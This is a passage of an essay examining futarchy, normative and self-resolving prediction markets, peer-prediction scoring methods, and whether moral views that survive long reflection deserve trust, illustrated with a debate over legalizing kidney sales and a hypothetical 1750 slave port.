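Suppose ministers consult the markets but decide for themselves, and they have unpublished figures on kidney disease. They are more likely to legalize sales if the figures are alarming. Traders who realize this will see legalization as a sign of bad news, so they will pay less for contracts that stand only if sales become legal, even if they think legalization would save lives. The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, compares this to vitamin D. People with high levels of it are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomized trials suggest that taking the vitamin lowers the risk only a little, if at all.

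Dynomight argues that letting the markets make the decision is not a sufficient remedy, using an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. After a week of trading, the organizers flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and cancel the other market. Coin A is more likely to land heads, yet you should pay more for a contract on coin B. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall and you will get your money back, while if they discover that it always lands heads, its price will rise and you will win.

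A user set up this market on Manifold, a site where people mostly trade with play money. The truth about coin B was to be revealed a day before the market closed. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders pushed the price of coin B to about 90%.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the price was badly biased, but attributes the bias to new information coming out after traders set prices and before somebody decides. By the time the Manifold market closed, everyone knew about coin B and the bias had gone. He therefore argues that a futarchy should announce the moment of decision in advance, use only the prices just before it, and let insiders trade. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that the markets approve. Traders would then have to consider cases in which the status quo continued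 by chance, so rejection would no longer be much evidence of anything.

This reply seems sufficient when a decision has a fixed date and little news is likely just before it, but it doesn't fully cover the kidney law. Random rejections would improve the forecast for the ban, but, as Hanson acknowledges, the forecast for legalization could still be biased. Correcting that forecast the same way would require the country to occasionally legalize organ sales at random, even when traders expected legalization to do harm.

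### Manipulation and noise

A company planning to open kidney clinics might gain far more from legalization than it would lose by overpaying for contracts. Hanson answers that other traders would profit by selling to the company until the price fell back, and that such easy profits would attract better-informed people. He cites laboratory experiments that support this. But *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes Othman and Sandholm's theoretical result that, in certain decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the policy can profit by causing the worse option to win.

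Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested manipulation on 817 markets on Manifold. They randomly assigned each market to receive a bet that raised the price by five percentage points, a bet that lowered it by five, or no bet. Other traders partly reversed the changes, mostly in the first week, but the effects were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders were harder to manipulate. A follow-up with a currency redeemable for dollars gave similar results.

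None of those markets decided anything, and Hanson expects a market that controls national policy to attract much more money. Even so, the kidney decision depends on a difference of half a point of welfare, so moving prices slightly for a few weeks could reverse it.

Ordinary noise could do the same. The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz, who would rather have markets forecast later evaluators' judgments, doubts that anyone could rely on the gap between two forecasts of GDP+ except for extremely large decisions. Hanson proposes that the main markets approve a rule under which smaller decisions use narrower measures, such as a stadium's profits. For kidney sales, the measure might be deaths on the waiting list. That would make the effect much easier to detect, but it would leave out fairness, which was half of the dispute.

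The wait for results is another difficulty because money tied up in a ten-year contract can't earn a return elsewhere. In an experiment reported in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), traders put 74.9% of their wealth into short-term markets but only 16.9% into long-term ones that paid no interest. The long wait made final prices only 0.72 percentage points less accurate. But markets with little money in them are easier to manipulate, and the paper suggests paying interest to keep traders in.

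### When the index improves and life doesn't

Hanson mentions the proverbial Soviet factory that was rewarded for the weight of the nails it made and so produced a few enormous ones. A futarchy could similarly pass laws that raise the official figure without achieving what voters meant it to measure, because traders make money by forecasting the figure itself.

For example, the health index might count deaths among patients on the kidney waiting list. Transplant centers already take patients off the list when they become too sick for surgery. A rule that removed them sooner would reduce deaths on the list without saving anyone. Traders who recognized this would still have to bet that the rule would improve the index, or lose money.

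Hanson proposes several safeguards. Independent agencies could each measure welfare, and the median of their figures would be used. The markets could not approve policies that change how the agencies measure it. The definition of welfare should also include everything important, even if the available measures are rough. To measure the beauty of city centers, for example, he suggests commissions that rank cities around the world. He rightly points out that any government guided by crude statistics runs the same risk. But an ordinary legislature that noticed the trick could vote against the rule, while a legislature in a futarchy would have to amend the definition of welfare.

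To allow for that, Hanson adds another market, which forecasts welfare as the legislature will define it a year later and can veto a policy. Suppose the current weight on fairness is 0.5 but traders expect legislators to raise it to 0.7. The main market would approve kidney sales, but the veto market would block them. The veto protects the country from mistakes that legislators would soon regret. But if next year's weight is the wrong one, the veto blocks a good law.

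### Grants, tokens and films

No country has tried futarchy. Most real trials have taken place in cryptocurrency, where the holders of a digital token often govern a project together.

In 2025 Optimism, an organization that runs a group of linked blockchains, used a form of futarchy to award grants. *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that forecasters and Optimism's usual Grants Council each picked five projects from the same 22. The aim was to raise the amount of money deposited in these projects on Optimism's blockchains over 84 days. After the organizers removed 4,122 suspected bots, 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades. They used play money, but the most accurate could win prizes.

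The forecasters and the council agreed on two projects. Deposits grew by about $32.5 million more in the forecasters' picks than in the council's. Most of that difference came from one project, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. The forecasters chose both the two best performers among all the picks and the worst.

Their forecasts were far too high. They expected their five projects to gain about $239 million in total, but a commenter calculated that the real gain was about $31 million. Their favorite, which they expected to gain $59 million, gained nothing. Optimism suspects that play money gave people no reason to avoid inflated forecasts, and that some traded to win grants for particular projects. One participant in the council's vote also complained of getting little more than a list of names, so the council may have been easy to beat. Each side picked only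 three projects that the other didn't, which is too few to show which method chooses better. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* also points out that picking projects that grow doesn't show that the grants made them grow.

MetaDAO, a cryptocurrency project, runs decision markets with real money for itself and other projects. According to Bankless' *the beauty of futarchy*, a proposal passes if the average price of the project's token over the trading period is at least 3% higher in the "pass" market than in the "fail" market. Traders have approved destroying some of MetaDAO's tokens against its team's wishes, and have shut down a fund and refunded its investors. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* reports that at least a dozen teams have used the system. According to a company filing cited by Blockworks, any three of six key holders can remove or cancel a proposal, so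 traders don't have complete control. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that such oversight is necessary because people can design proposals that raise the "pass" price without making the token more valuable.

These trials show that traders can make binding decisions about money and sometimes overrule the people in charge. But the goal of each trial was set beforehand. Optimism wanted deposits, and MetaDAO's token holders presumably want a higher token price. Neither had to weigh its goal against anything like fairness. Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* describes a small experiment that may come closest to a bet on values, in which traders forecast how one man would rate films.

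### A bet can't set the weight

Suppose Anna, who supports kidney sales, would give fairness a weight of 0.5, and Ben, who opposes them, would give it 0.7. Without a forecast, they may argue for years about whether sellers would suffer. If traders expect fairness to fall by 4 points instead of 5, legalization raises welfare at both weights (by 1 point for Anna and 0.2 for Ben), and Ben has to find another objection or change his mind. If traders expect a fall of 8 points, legalization lowers welfare at both weights, and Anna has to find another argument or change her mind. The difference in weights affects the decision only if the expected fall is between about 4.3 and 6 points. People can therefore use futarchy to learn whether their moral disagreement matters to a particular policy, which is especially useful when each side suspects the other of ignoring the facts.

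It also limits how people can vote on the weight. Once the forecasts are public, Ben can see that any weight above 0.6 will keep the ban. But the same weight will apply to every other policy, so if he exaggerates it to stop kidney sales, he may also block a vaccine program he supports. Hanson imagines legislators improving the definition in roughly this way. They would compare the choices that different versions would lead to, in real or hypothetical cases, and keep the version whose errors seem most tolerable. This resembles the way Rawls tested principles against considered judgments. It can reveal that Ben's views are inconsistent, but the legislators have to use their own moral judgments to decide what counts as an error.

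In *Futarchy vs. Predictocracy*, Hanson accepts that legislators will sometimes define welfare badly, for the same reasons they now pass bad bills, but he thinks much better forecasts of what policies do would more than make up for this. That is a reasonable argument for a form of government, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether the right weight is 0.5 or 0.7. Suppose the legislature chooses 0.5, the country legalizes kidney sales, and ten years later both indices have changed exactly as forecast. Welfare has risen half a point under Anna's weight and fallen half a point under Ben's. The exchange pays the traders the same amount whether Anna or Ben is right about the weight.

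## Can a market pay out on a value judgment?

A futarchy settles bets by measurement, but an exchange could also settle them by a person's verdict. In what Abramowicz calls a normative market, traders forecast what a later evaluator will say should have been done. The evaluator can weigh health against fairness however she thinks best, so nobody has to write a formula for welfare in advance.

### A random evaluator

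Abramowicz, writing on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, presents the design as a way around a familiar trade-off. If everyone votes on every question, the result represents the group, but most voters know little about the question. A few people who study it would know more, but they may not represent the group.

For the kidney law, an exchange might offer a contract that pays $1 if an evaluator concludes that the country should have legalized kidney sales. The government subsidizes the trading to give people a reason to study the question. The price settles at 67 cents, and the government legalizes sales because it treats any price above 50 cents as a yes. A computer then picks a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is above 0.10, the exchange returns everyone's money and nobody evaluates the decision. Otherwise, the organizers pick the evaluator at random from a qualified body.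 She listens to detailed arguments and explains at length what she would have decided, and the exchange pays the traders accordingly.

Her verdict doesn't change the law. If she would have kept the ban, the people who bought at 67 cents lose their money, but sales stay legal. Abramowicz thinks it hardly matters if a particular evaluator is foolish, because traders don't know who she will be and have to forecast the average view of everyone who might be drawn. A price of 67 cents means they expect about two thirds of the body to favor legalization. If the country had let one member decide, the ban would have had a one-in-three chance of surviving.

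Because evaluations are rare, each can be thorough. The country pays for one careful inquiry in ten and gets a forecast of all ten. Ought's researchers similarly hoped to predict many slow judgments after collecting only a few. Abramowicz would rather draw evaluators from something like the judiciary than from the public, since "an informed dolt is still a dolt". He also suggests waiting a decade or so before evaluating, in case the body is currently unbalanced.

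He calls a government that made all its decisions this way a predictocracy, also the title of his book. He doesn't recommend one, and thinks a normative market could only advise a legislature instead. Some courts already do something similar without a market. Abramowicz (2006) points out in *Predictive Decisionmaking* that when American federal judges have to apply state law on a point the state's highest court has never settled, they generally predict what that court would decide, instead of deciding what they think best.

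### Judging when the decision is over

In another post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Abramowicz argues that people judge more honestly after a decision has been made. Suppose a country has promised never to let anyone exploit the poor for their bodies, and a judge has to decide whether a kidney market would break that promise. If she badly wants the market, she may persuade herself that it wouldn't. An evaluator who answers the same question ten years later can't create or stop the market, so she has less reason to distort what the promise means.

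Bribery would also be harder, because a company that wanted to open kidney clinics would have to convince today's traders that it would bribe an unknown person years from now, after it already had the law it wanted. This helps with the financial bias that Sherman described.

Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the book on his blog, Bayesian Investor, expects this to work in some cases but thinks that in many others the evaluator will effectively be part of the interest group concerned. That could easily happen with kidneys. If the qualified body consists of transplant surgeons, some of them will be running the clinics by the time they judge whether the clinics should exist. Officials who like power will still like it ten years later, and McCluskey thinks futarchy would do more to restrain them.

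Abramowicz imagines markets for individual small-claims cases, and even for how nice a person is, at a subsidy of a few dollars per person. McCluskey thinks that figure is too low by several orders of magnitude. This objection is weaker for a national law on organ sales, which matters enough to justify an expensive market.

Bayesian Investor's *Predictocracy (part 2)* (2008) raises a question that is more damaging for anyone who hopes to learn what is right. Suppose a bigger subsidy makes traders better at forecasting evaluators' verdicts. The traders may have found better arguments, or they may have noticed that the weather on the day affects what evaluators decide. The market pays the same for either discovery. A record of accurate forecasts would therefore show that traders understand the evaluators, but it wouldn't show that the evaluators are right about kidney sales.

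### Two forecasts that disagree

Hanson prefers futarchy because he thinks a normative market would preserve the public's mistakes about what policies do. Its traders would predict the verdicts of legislators who pander to voters, and voters can misjudge a past policy nearly as easily as a proposed one. Abramowicz replies with a case in which all we know about a policy is that traders in one market expect it to raise the official measure of welfare, while traders in another expect people to conclude years later that it was a bad idea. Abramowicz would tentatively suspect that the measure had left something out, but he thinks Hanson would suspect that the later judges would overlook a real effect of the policy.

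With kidney sales, either the welfare index or the evaluator could be right. The index may leave out humiliation, which an evaluator would notice as soon as she talked to sellers. But she can't talk to the patients who would have died without the market, because nobody knows who they are, and she may give them too little weight for that reason alone.

The explanation she has to write would help distinguish the two possibilities. If she condemns the market because she believes it saved nobody, and the records show that it saved thousands, Hanson has his example. If her facts are correct and she still condemns it, she disagrees with the index about values, and the traders' success in predicting her verdict is no reason to prefer her values to the legislature's.

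In Overcoming Bias' *Deliberation in Prediction Markets*, Hanson also repeats his charge that Abramowicz's conclusions rest on intuition, without laboratory experiments, field trials or standard economic models. Abramowicz answered that he had published a mathematical treatment of one design. Hanson replied that the design's advantages came from unrealistic limits on what traders could do, and that an ordinary market with the same limits would have the same advantages. The closest thing to a trial since then may be the Kleros experiment on film ratings.

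### A price with nothing behind it

Some designers have tried to do without an evaluator because a trustworthy one is hard to find. Abramowicz's book also proposes self-resolving markets, which pay traders according to the market's own later prices. McCluskey called the idea bizarre and probably too easy to manipulate.

A market whose contracts pay only their own closing price looks like a bubble in an asset with no fundamental value. Even an overpriced share is a claim on a company's profits. But if everyone expects a contract on "kidney sales are wrong" to close at 90 cents, then 90 cents is a sensible price whatever anyone thinks about kidney sales, and 10 cents would be just as sensible if everyone expected that. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, made a related objection to one of Abramowicz's other designs, saying that payments based on traders' own opinions turn a market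 into a popularity contest.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a version that avoids some of these problems. Traders arrive one at a time, and each sees all the earlier forecasts before stating a probability. After each forecast, the market has a small, fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the last trader becomes the reference trader, and her forecast is used in place of the truth. The organizer pays the last few traders, including the reference trader, a flat fee. Each earlier trader is paid for improving on the forecast before hers.

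The payment uses cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one probability forecast matches another. If the reference trader's forecast is r, a forecast of q scores

r·ln(q) + (1 − r)·ln(1 − q),

and higher (less negative) is better. Suppose the current forecast that kidney sales are wrong is 0.5, a trader changes it to 0.7, and the reference trader later says 0.8. The old forecast scores ln(0.5) = −0.693. The new one scores 0.8 × ln(0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.3) = −0.526. She earns the difference, 0.167, or $16.70 if the organizer pays $100 a point. Going all the way to 0.8 would have earned her $19.30, but overshooting to 0.95 would have earned only about $5. If the reference trader had said 0.3, her move to 0.7 would have cost her about $26.

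The random closing time makes manipulation risky. If traders knew the deadline, one could wait until the last second and have her own forecast set the payments. Because the closing time is random, she can't tell whether anyone will trade after her. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (Bayesian Investor, 2024), McCluskey calls this feature an important improvement. He estimates that if 10 of 100 traders want to push the result one way, there is roughly a 10% chance that one of them sets the payments.

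### When honesty pays

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium in their market. If everyone else reports what they believe, you earn the most on average by doing the same.

A trader does best by stating the forecast she expects the reference trader to make. Suppose she believes the probability is 0.7. The reference trader will have learned from her forecast and from later information that could point either way, so her best guess about the reference trader's final forecast is also 0.7.

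She does have an incentive to exaggerate, because two people who agree on 0.95 score better than two who agree on 0.7. Reporting 0.9 might pull the reference trader toward certainty. But her exaggeration matters less as more people with their own information arrive after her, and Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how many are enough. Suppose each piece of private information has at least a 10% chance of turning up, whether the claim is true or false, and separates the two cases by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Then 52 later arrivals guarantee that she expects a final forecast within one percentage point of her honest belief. Traders near the end get the flat fee because too few people come after them.

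The proof needs several assumptions. Traders are rational and indifferent to risk, and everyone knows this. They share a common prior, so before receiving any private information they would all give the same probability to the claim and to every piece of evidence anyone might hold. Different evidence always leads to different beliefs, so traders can work out from a forecast what its author knew. Every trader's evidence is at least slightly informative but never overwhelming. Once you know whether the claim is true, knowing one trader's evidence doesn't help you predict another's.

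Most of these are standard in the theory of ordinary prediction markets, but the last is a serious problem for moral questions. If fifty people learned from their parents that selling an organ is shameful, their views aren't fifty independent pieces of evidence that it is wrong. A reference trader who treats them as independent will count the same upbringing fifty times and become nearly certain that selling an organ is wrong.

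The common prior is no easier to defend. Anna and Ben can know all the same facts about kidney sales and still start from different moral views. *Carroll Mechanisms* considers a self-resolving market with two such groups and concludes that honesty no longer pays in general, because the organizer may score members of one group by the other group's standard. Suppose 60% of traders agree with Ben and put the probability that sales are wrong at 0.9, while 40% agree with Anna and put it at 0.2. If the reference trader is equally likely to be any of them and reports honestly, the average final forecast is

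0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

Anna and Ben now both earn the most by saying 0.62, though neither believes it. The figure reflects the sizes of the two camps, which an ordinary poll could have measured for less money.

### Betting on an urn

In *Self-resolving information markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) reply to the bubble charge. They compare the danger to the economist John Maynard Keynes's account of the stock market, in which investors try to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be. They argue that traders who want to coordinate will take the question at face value and bet on what they think the answer is, because the question is the only thing they can all see. They add that stock prices usually respond to companies' real prospects even though no final event ever reveals what a share was worth. This comparison slightly favors their case, because shares pay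 dividends.

An experiment tested the idea with six people and ten urns of black and white balls. In each round, three people traded in an ordinary market, which paid according to the true share of black balls. The other three traded in a self-resolving market, which paid according to its own closing price. Everyone received small random samples from the urn. The self-resolving markets had an average squared error of 0.012, compared with 0.033 for the ordinary ones.

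Nearly all of that difference came from one round, in which the ordinary market closed at 72% and the true share was 28%. Without that round, the two averages are about 0.013 and 0.014. The experiment was far too small to detect a general difference, as its authors say. The instructions also told traders that the closing price represents the market's judgment about the urn, which may have encouraged them to take the question literally. One trader remarked afterward that the samples were all there was to go on. *Self-resolving Information Markets*, a later comparative study by Ahlstrom-Vij, also concludes that such markets could match ordinary ones in accuracy.

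Srinivasan and colleagues also reply that if everyone settles on 90 cents and stays there, nobody improves on anybody else's forecast and nobody earns anything, so traders would do better to be honest. This incentive works well when new information keeps arriving, because a trader can profit by getting to the answer before the others. But McCluskey thinks such a market is pointless when nobody expects later traders to know more, as with the question of how many angels can fit on the head of a pin. Kidney sales fall somewhere in between, because later traders will know more about what happened to sellers but perhaps no more about whether a society may let its poor sell organs.

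People also find dishonest ways to agree when they can. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 such mechanisms, describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple game that paid them based on how their reports compared with other people's. Over repeated rounds, they learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better. Workers on a fixed wage were more truthful. However, the game was unusually easy to exploit, and reporting honestly took no effort. Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test their own design with real people.

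### Answers more common than expected

Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, scores people's answers without any trading. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than people predicted, and the predictions earn points for accuracy.

Suppose 30% of respondents say that kidney sales are acceptable, and everyone had predicted 20%. That answer scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41. The other 70% score ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13, so the minority does better. Honesty is supposed to raise a respondent's expected score because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who accepts kidney sales will usually expect that view to be more common than its opponents expect, so she should also expect it to be more common than predicted.

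The method works best with many people. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which adapts it for training language models, mentions a case with three respondents in which honesty is no longer the best strategy. Like Srinivasan's market, the method assumes a common prior, and Lehmann notes that no study has reported checking whether respondents shared one.

Most experiments on Bayesian truth serum don't really test it, because researchers usually tell participants that honesty will maximize their reward without explaining how the scoring works. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method. It is fairly effective. In a study by Weaver and Prelec, people asked how much of their earnings they would hypothetically give away said 77%, while people who actually had to pay gave 44%. Those told that honesty would maximize their reward said 47%. In another of their experiments,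 participants received no such message, only their changing scores, and gradually stopped claiming to recognize made-up names. Lehmann concludes that the evidence for designs of this kind is still sparse and weak.

A method that brings 77% down to 47% would be valuable in moral surveys, where many people give the answer they think sounds decent. It would help Ben find out whether his neighbors oppose kidney sales as much as they claim, but not whether they are right.

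### Two teams guessing each other

Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues introduced in 2021, divides forecasters into teams and pays each team according to how close its median forecast comes to another team's. If each team expects the other to work hard and be well informed, its best way to predict the other's answer is to look for the correct one.

In the experiment Lehmann describes, 1,284 people made forecasts on ten tasks. Some were paid for accuracy, some were paid for predicting what a group of proven forecasters would say, and the rest had no incentive. The people who predicted the proven forecasters were more accurate than the group with no incentive, and the small gap between them and the people paid for accuracy was not statistically significant. They also spent as long on the questions and consulted as many sources. Lehmann objects that they were predicting a team they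 had reason to think was better than themselves, whereas the proposal has similar teams predict each other.

A second study came closer to the proposal. Two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many COVID-19 deaths various policies would prevent, and the teams' medians were fairly similar. Nobody could check those estimates, because nobody can observe the deaths that would have occurred under a different policy.

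A newer experiment supports the general approach. Lehmann reports that Atanasov and colleagues (2025) scored forecasts of unlikely events against a combination of other people's forecasts. Compared with paying no incentive, this improved accuracy about as much as Brier scoring did.

These results are encouraging for questions where effort brings people closer to a fact. If two teams of philosophers predicted each other's views on kidney sales, part of their effort would go into learning what the other team had read and whom it admired. They could agree closely because they had trained in the same few departments.

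### A slave port in 1750

In a hypothetical British port in 1750, 95% of people, including the judges and the traders, think slavery is acceptable. A market there trades on the claim that slavery is wrong.

Suppose a self-resolving market opens at 0.5 and the reference trader reports 0.05. At $100 a point, the person who lowered the forecast from 0.5 to 0.05 earns about $49, and an abolitionist who then raised it to 0.95 loses $265. Under reciprocal scoring, two teams would both answer near 0.05 and collect their reward. Neither case requires anyone to lie or conspire, because the organizer pays people for predicting what others will report, and those others are sincerely mistaken.

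Bayesian truth serum does a little better. If everyone predicts that 2% will condemn slavery and 5% do, the abolitionists score ln(0.05/0.02) = 0.92, and everyone else scores slightly below zero. People who keep unpopular doubts to themselves therefore have a reason to voice them. But if everyone had predicted 10%, the abolitionists would have scored −0.69 for the same answer. And if the 5% had been people who wanted to extend slavery to the port's own poor, and everyone had predicted 2%, they would also have scored 0.92.

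The result of a normative market depends on the evaluation date, so choosing the date means choosing which generation's judgment to trust. An evaluator drawn from the local judges in 1760 would almost certainly approve of slavery, so the contract that slavery is wrong would trade at around 5 cents. If the evaluator were instead a British judge in 1850, after Parliament had abolished slavery in most of the empire, the same contract would very probably pay $1. A long delay can therefore reward traders who recognize an error before their neighbors do, but it can also reward traders who foresee that later generations will make a new one.

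### Paying for evidence

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a self-resolving market that is meant to depend less on traders' beliefs about each other's beliefs. Traders can submit evidence as well as forecasts, and the market closes once it has a set number of pieces of evidence. Each piece counts for or against each possible answer. The organizer then draws the result at random, with better odds for the answer that has more support. If 60 of 100 pieces support one answer and 40 support the other, a typical setting would give the first an 88% chance of winning. Hossain and colleagues prove that traders can gain very little by holding evidence back.

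The main example is finding out which of two language models is better at a task. Each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer, and it supports whichever model answers correctly. Another language model checks the submissions, and traders who disagree can stake money on a challenge. The market therefore depends on evidence that anyone can inspect afterward.

Anna and Ben could use such a market to establish whether kidney sellers end up in worse health. For the claim that kidney sales are wrong, someone has to decide which answer each piece of evidence supports. Suppose a trader submits an interview with a seller who says she would do it again. Anna counts it in favor of kidney sales, but Ben counts it against them because, he says, poverty has taught the seller to expect very little. Whoever rules on the challenge has to judge which of them is right about what makes a sale wrong.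 In the port in 1750, a passage of scripture that mentions slaves without condemning slavery would have passed as evidence that slavery was acceptable, and few people would have staked money on challenging it.

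## Do moral views that survive long reflection deserve more trust?

An abolitionist in the port of 1750 would have lost money in those markets, but hardly anyone today shares her neighbors' approval of slavery. Perhaps a moral view earns trust when people keep accepting it through objections, new information and time, but by 1750 approval of slavery had also lasted more than two thousand years. Aristotle, who thought harder about ethics than almost anyone, had defended it.

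### Homer in Paris

The Scottish philosopher David Hume proposed a test of this kind for art in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). In a passage that appears in *Readings in the History of Æsthetics*, he notes that Homer pleased people in Athens and Rome and still pleases them in Paris and London. Authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable for a while, he says, but foreigners and later generations see his faults. Hume was answering skeptics who hold that a feeling can't be mistaken because it refers to nothing beyond itself, so if one reader loves a poem and another is bored by it, neither is wrong.

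The test of time works only because local prejudices change as the years pass. A Roman might admire a poem because the emperor liked it, but the emperor's taste wouldn't sway a later reader in London. If readers still admire the poem after the government, religion and language have all changed, none of those explains their admiration, and the poem's quality becomes a better explanation.

Hume also appeals to "true judges", critics with good sense, delicate feelings, practice, experience of comparing works, and no prejudice. Readers have long objected that this is circular, because we identify good critics by their approval of good art and good art by the approval of good critics. The philosopher Peter Kivy argued in 1967 that the circle is only partial, since we can find out whether someone is sensible or prejudiced without considering her taste in art. Practice and comparison are harder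 to assess independently, because a critic has to practice on good works. Perhaps the test of time can identify those works without relying on any particular critic.

Hume doesn't extend the test of time to morals. Although Homer's poetry had passed that test, Hume complains in the same essay that some of its characters lack humanity and decency, which he thinks makes the poems worse. He judges them by the moral standards of Edinburgh in 1757 and doesn't ask how long those standards had lasted. He thinks a person who is confident of his moral standard is right not to bend it to please a poet.

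A prejudice that people share everywhere would also pass a test of survival. Men in Athens, Rome, Paris and London all thought that wives should obey their husbands, so that opinion had survived the same changes as admiration for Homer.

### An open invitation

John Stuart Mill set a stricter test than how long a belief has lasted. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that the only protection for even our best-supported beliefs is an open invitation to everyone to prove them wrong. In his view, we may presume that an opinion is true because people have had every chance to refute it and have failed, but not in order to stop them from trying. The approval of slavery does badly on this test, because slaves had the strongest objections to it and, for most of those two thousand years, nobody in power had to listen to them.

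Mill believed that persecution had often suppressed true opinions, sometimes for centuries. He thought their one advantage was that people kept rediscovering them until they reappeared in a more tolerant age. A view's defeat is therefore weak evidence against it if its opponents won by force.

In *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), the philosopher Crispin Wright calls a claim superassertible if people could have good grounds for it, and some of those grounds would survive any amount of further scrutiny and new information. He suggests that truth may amount to this in some areas, and morality is a candidate. On this view, kidney sales are wrong if the case against them would hold up however much anyone learned. This requires only investigators who can always learn a little more, not an all-knowing judge.

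But people can observe only that a claim has survived so far, which doesn't show that it would survive all further scrutiny. They also need standards for what counts as good grounds. In the port of 1750, where people accepted scripture as evidence, the claim that slaves should obey their masters could have stayed well supported through centuries of careful scholarship.

### Ten thousand years of philosophy

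The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord want humanity to undertake this kind of test deliberately. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews from 2018 in which MacAskill explains the proposal. He notes that confident, intelligent people, including Aristotle, made moral errors, and infers that we are probably making errors just as bad. He therefore proposes that humanity first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing, then spend a very long time working out what is valuable before it settles other star systems or does anything else it can't undo. In one interview he imagines ten billion people debating this for ten thousand years, and in another he suggests it might take a million years.

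MacAskill wants these people to have more knowledge, intelligence and empathy than we have, and to make as few commitments in advance as possible, including about which method of moral reasoning to use. AI systems could supply arguments, but people would make the judgments, at least at first.

Hanson thinks a long reflection would be a disaster. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (Overcoming Bias, 2021), he argues that within a few decades many small, ordinary choices add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require what amounts to a world government. People would get used to a static society devoted to discussing values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

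In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argues that a long reflection could allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Another answers that, with unlimited resources, hardly anything except extinction is irreversible. This seems right, and it means that before the reflection has reached any conclusion about what matters, somebody has to decide which changes would be too hard to reverse. The forum's reference entry, *Long reflection*, describes a similar objection, that people can't make humanity safe without making some of the decisions they were supposed to postpone. Other participants in the discussion defend the proposal by pointing out that most human societies have changed very little, and that even a permanent reflection would be better than extinction.

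MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, which he calls "viatopia" in a 2026 piece for the research organization Forethought. He uses the term for a state of society from which humanity would be well placed to reach an excellent future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like.

Even if the political problems could be solved, moral views that survived ten thousand years of debate would be hard to interpret, because the debate would have changed the people judging them. In Hanson's static society, for example, the belief that change is dangerous would probably do very well, because the society's institutions would depend on people holding it. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the possibility that restricting physical progress would make people worse at reasoning. One of Hanson's commenters expects the ideas that spread best to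 take over.

*Philosophical Multicore* points out that we know something about which moral arguments convince people but have no theory of which ones should. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that MacAskill's recent work assumes, without defending it, that reflection is how people would arrive at correct moral views. Ten thousand years of debate would favor convincing arguments, but it would favor true conclusions only if convincing arguments tend to have true conclusions.

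### What to write down

Shorter reflections are easier to organize, and researchers can record how views fare in them. If the few hundred citizens spent a year on the kidney question, the researchers would first write down the exact claim each person accepts, because people can narrow a claim and still appear to hold it. Someone might start out believing that it is wrong to pay anyone for a kidney, then meet a prosperous and contented seller and decide that it is only wrong to pay people who are in debt. She would say she still opposes kidney sales, but she would have given up her original claim.

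The record should also show who holds each view and what they stand to gain from it. For every objection, it should give the date and the person's answer before hearing it, immediately afterward and some months later. Opponents of a view should choose the objections to it, since its supporters will be tempted to choose weak ones. An objection that people hear twenty times in twenty years counts as only one challenge. Researchers could roughly test whether an objection is serious by seeing whether it sways undecided people who are hearing it for the first time. This would measure how persuasive the objection is, which may differ from how good it is, but nobody would need an opinion on the moral question to apply the test.

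Researchers also have to keep track of participants who drop out. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, invited people to five short sessions of judgments about kidney patients, spread over up to two weeks. Of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and only 132 completed all five. A study that asked people to argue about moral questions for a year could easily lose a larger share. If people who begin to doubt a view are also more likely to drop out, the view will seem to survive reflection better than it does.

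### Twenty challenges

Suppose a true moral view has a 0.98 chance of surviving each serious challenge, and a false one has a 0.90 chance. Surviving one challenge then favors truth by 0.98 to 0.90, or about 1.09 to 1. If the challenges are independent of each other, the ratios multiply:

two challenges: (0.98 / 0.90)² ≈ 1.2

twenty challenges: (0.98 / 0.90)²⁰ ≈ 5.5

Someone who began with a credence of 0.5 in a view would reach 0.54 after it survived two serious challenges and 0.85 after it survived twenty. A view that has survived two such challenges in five hundred years therefore deserves less trust than one that has survived twenty in a decade.

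Failing a challenge is much stronger evidence against a moral view than surviving one is for it. On the same assumptions, a true view fails a challenge 2% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. A failure is therefore five times as likely if the view is false, which is nearly enough to cancel the evidence from surviving twenty earlier challenges.

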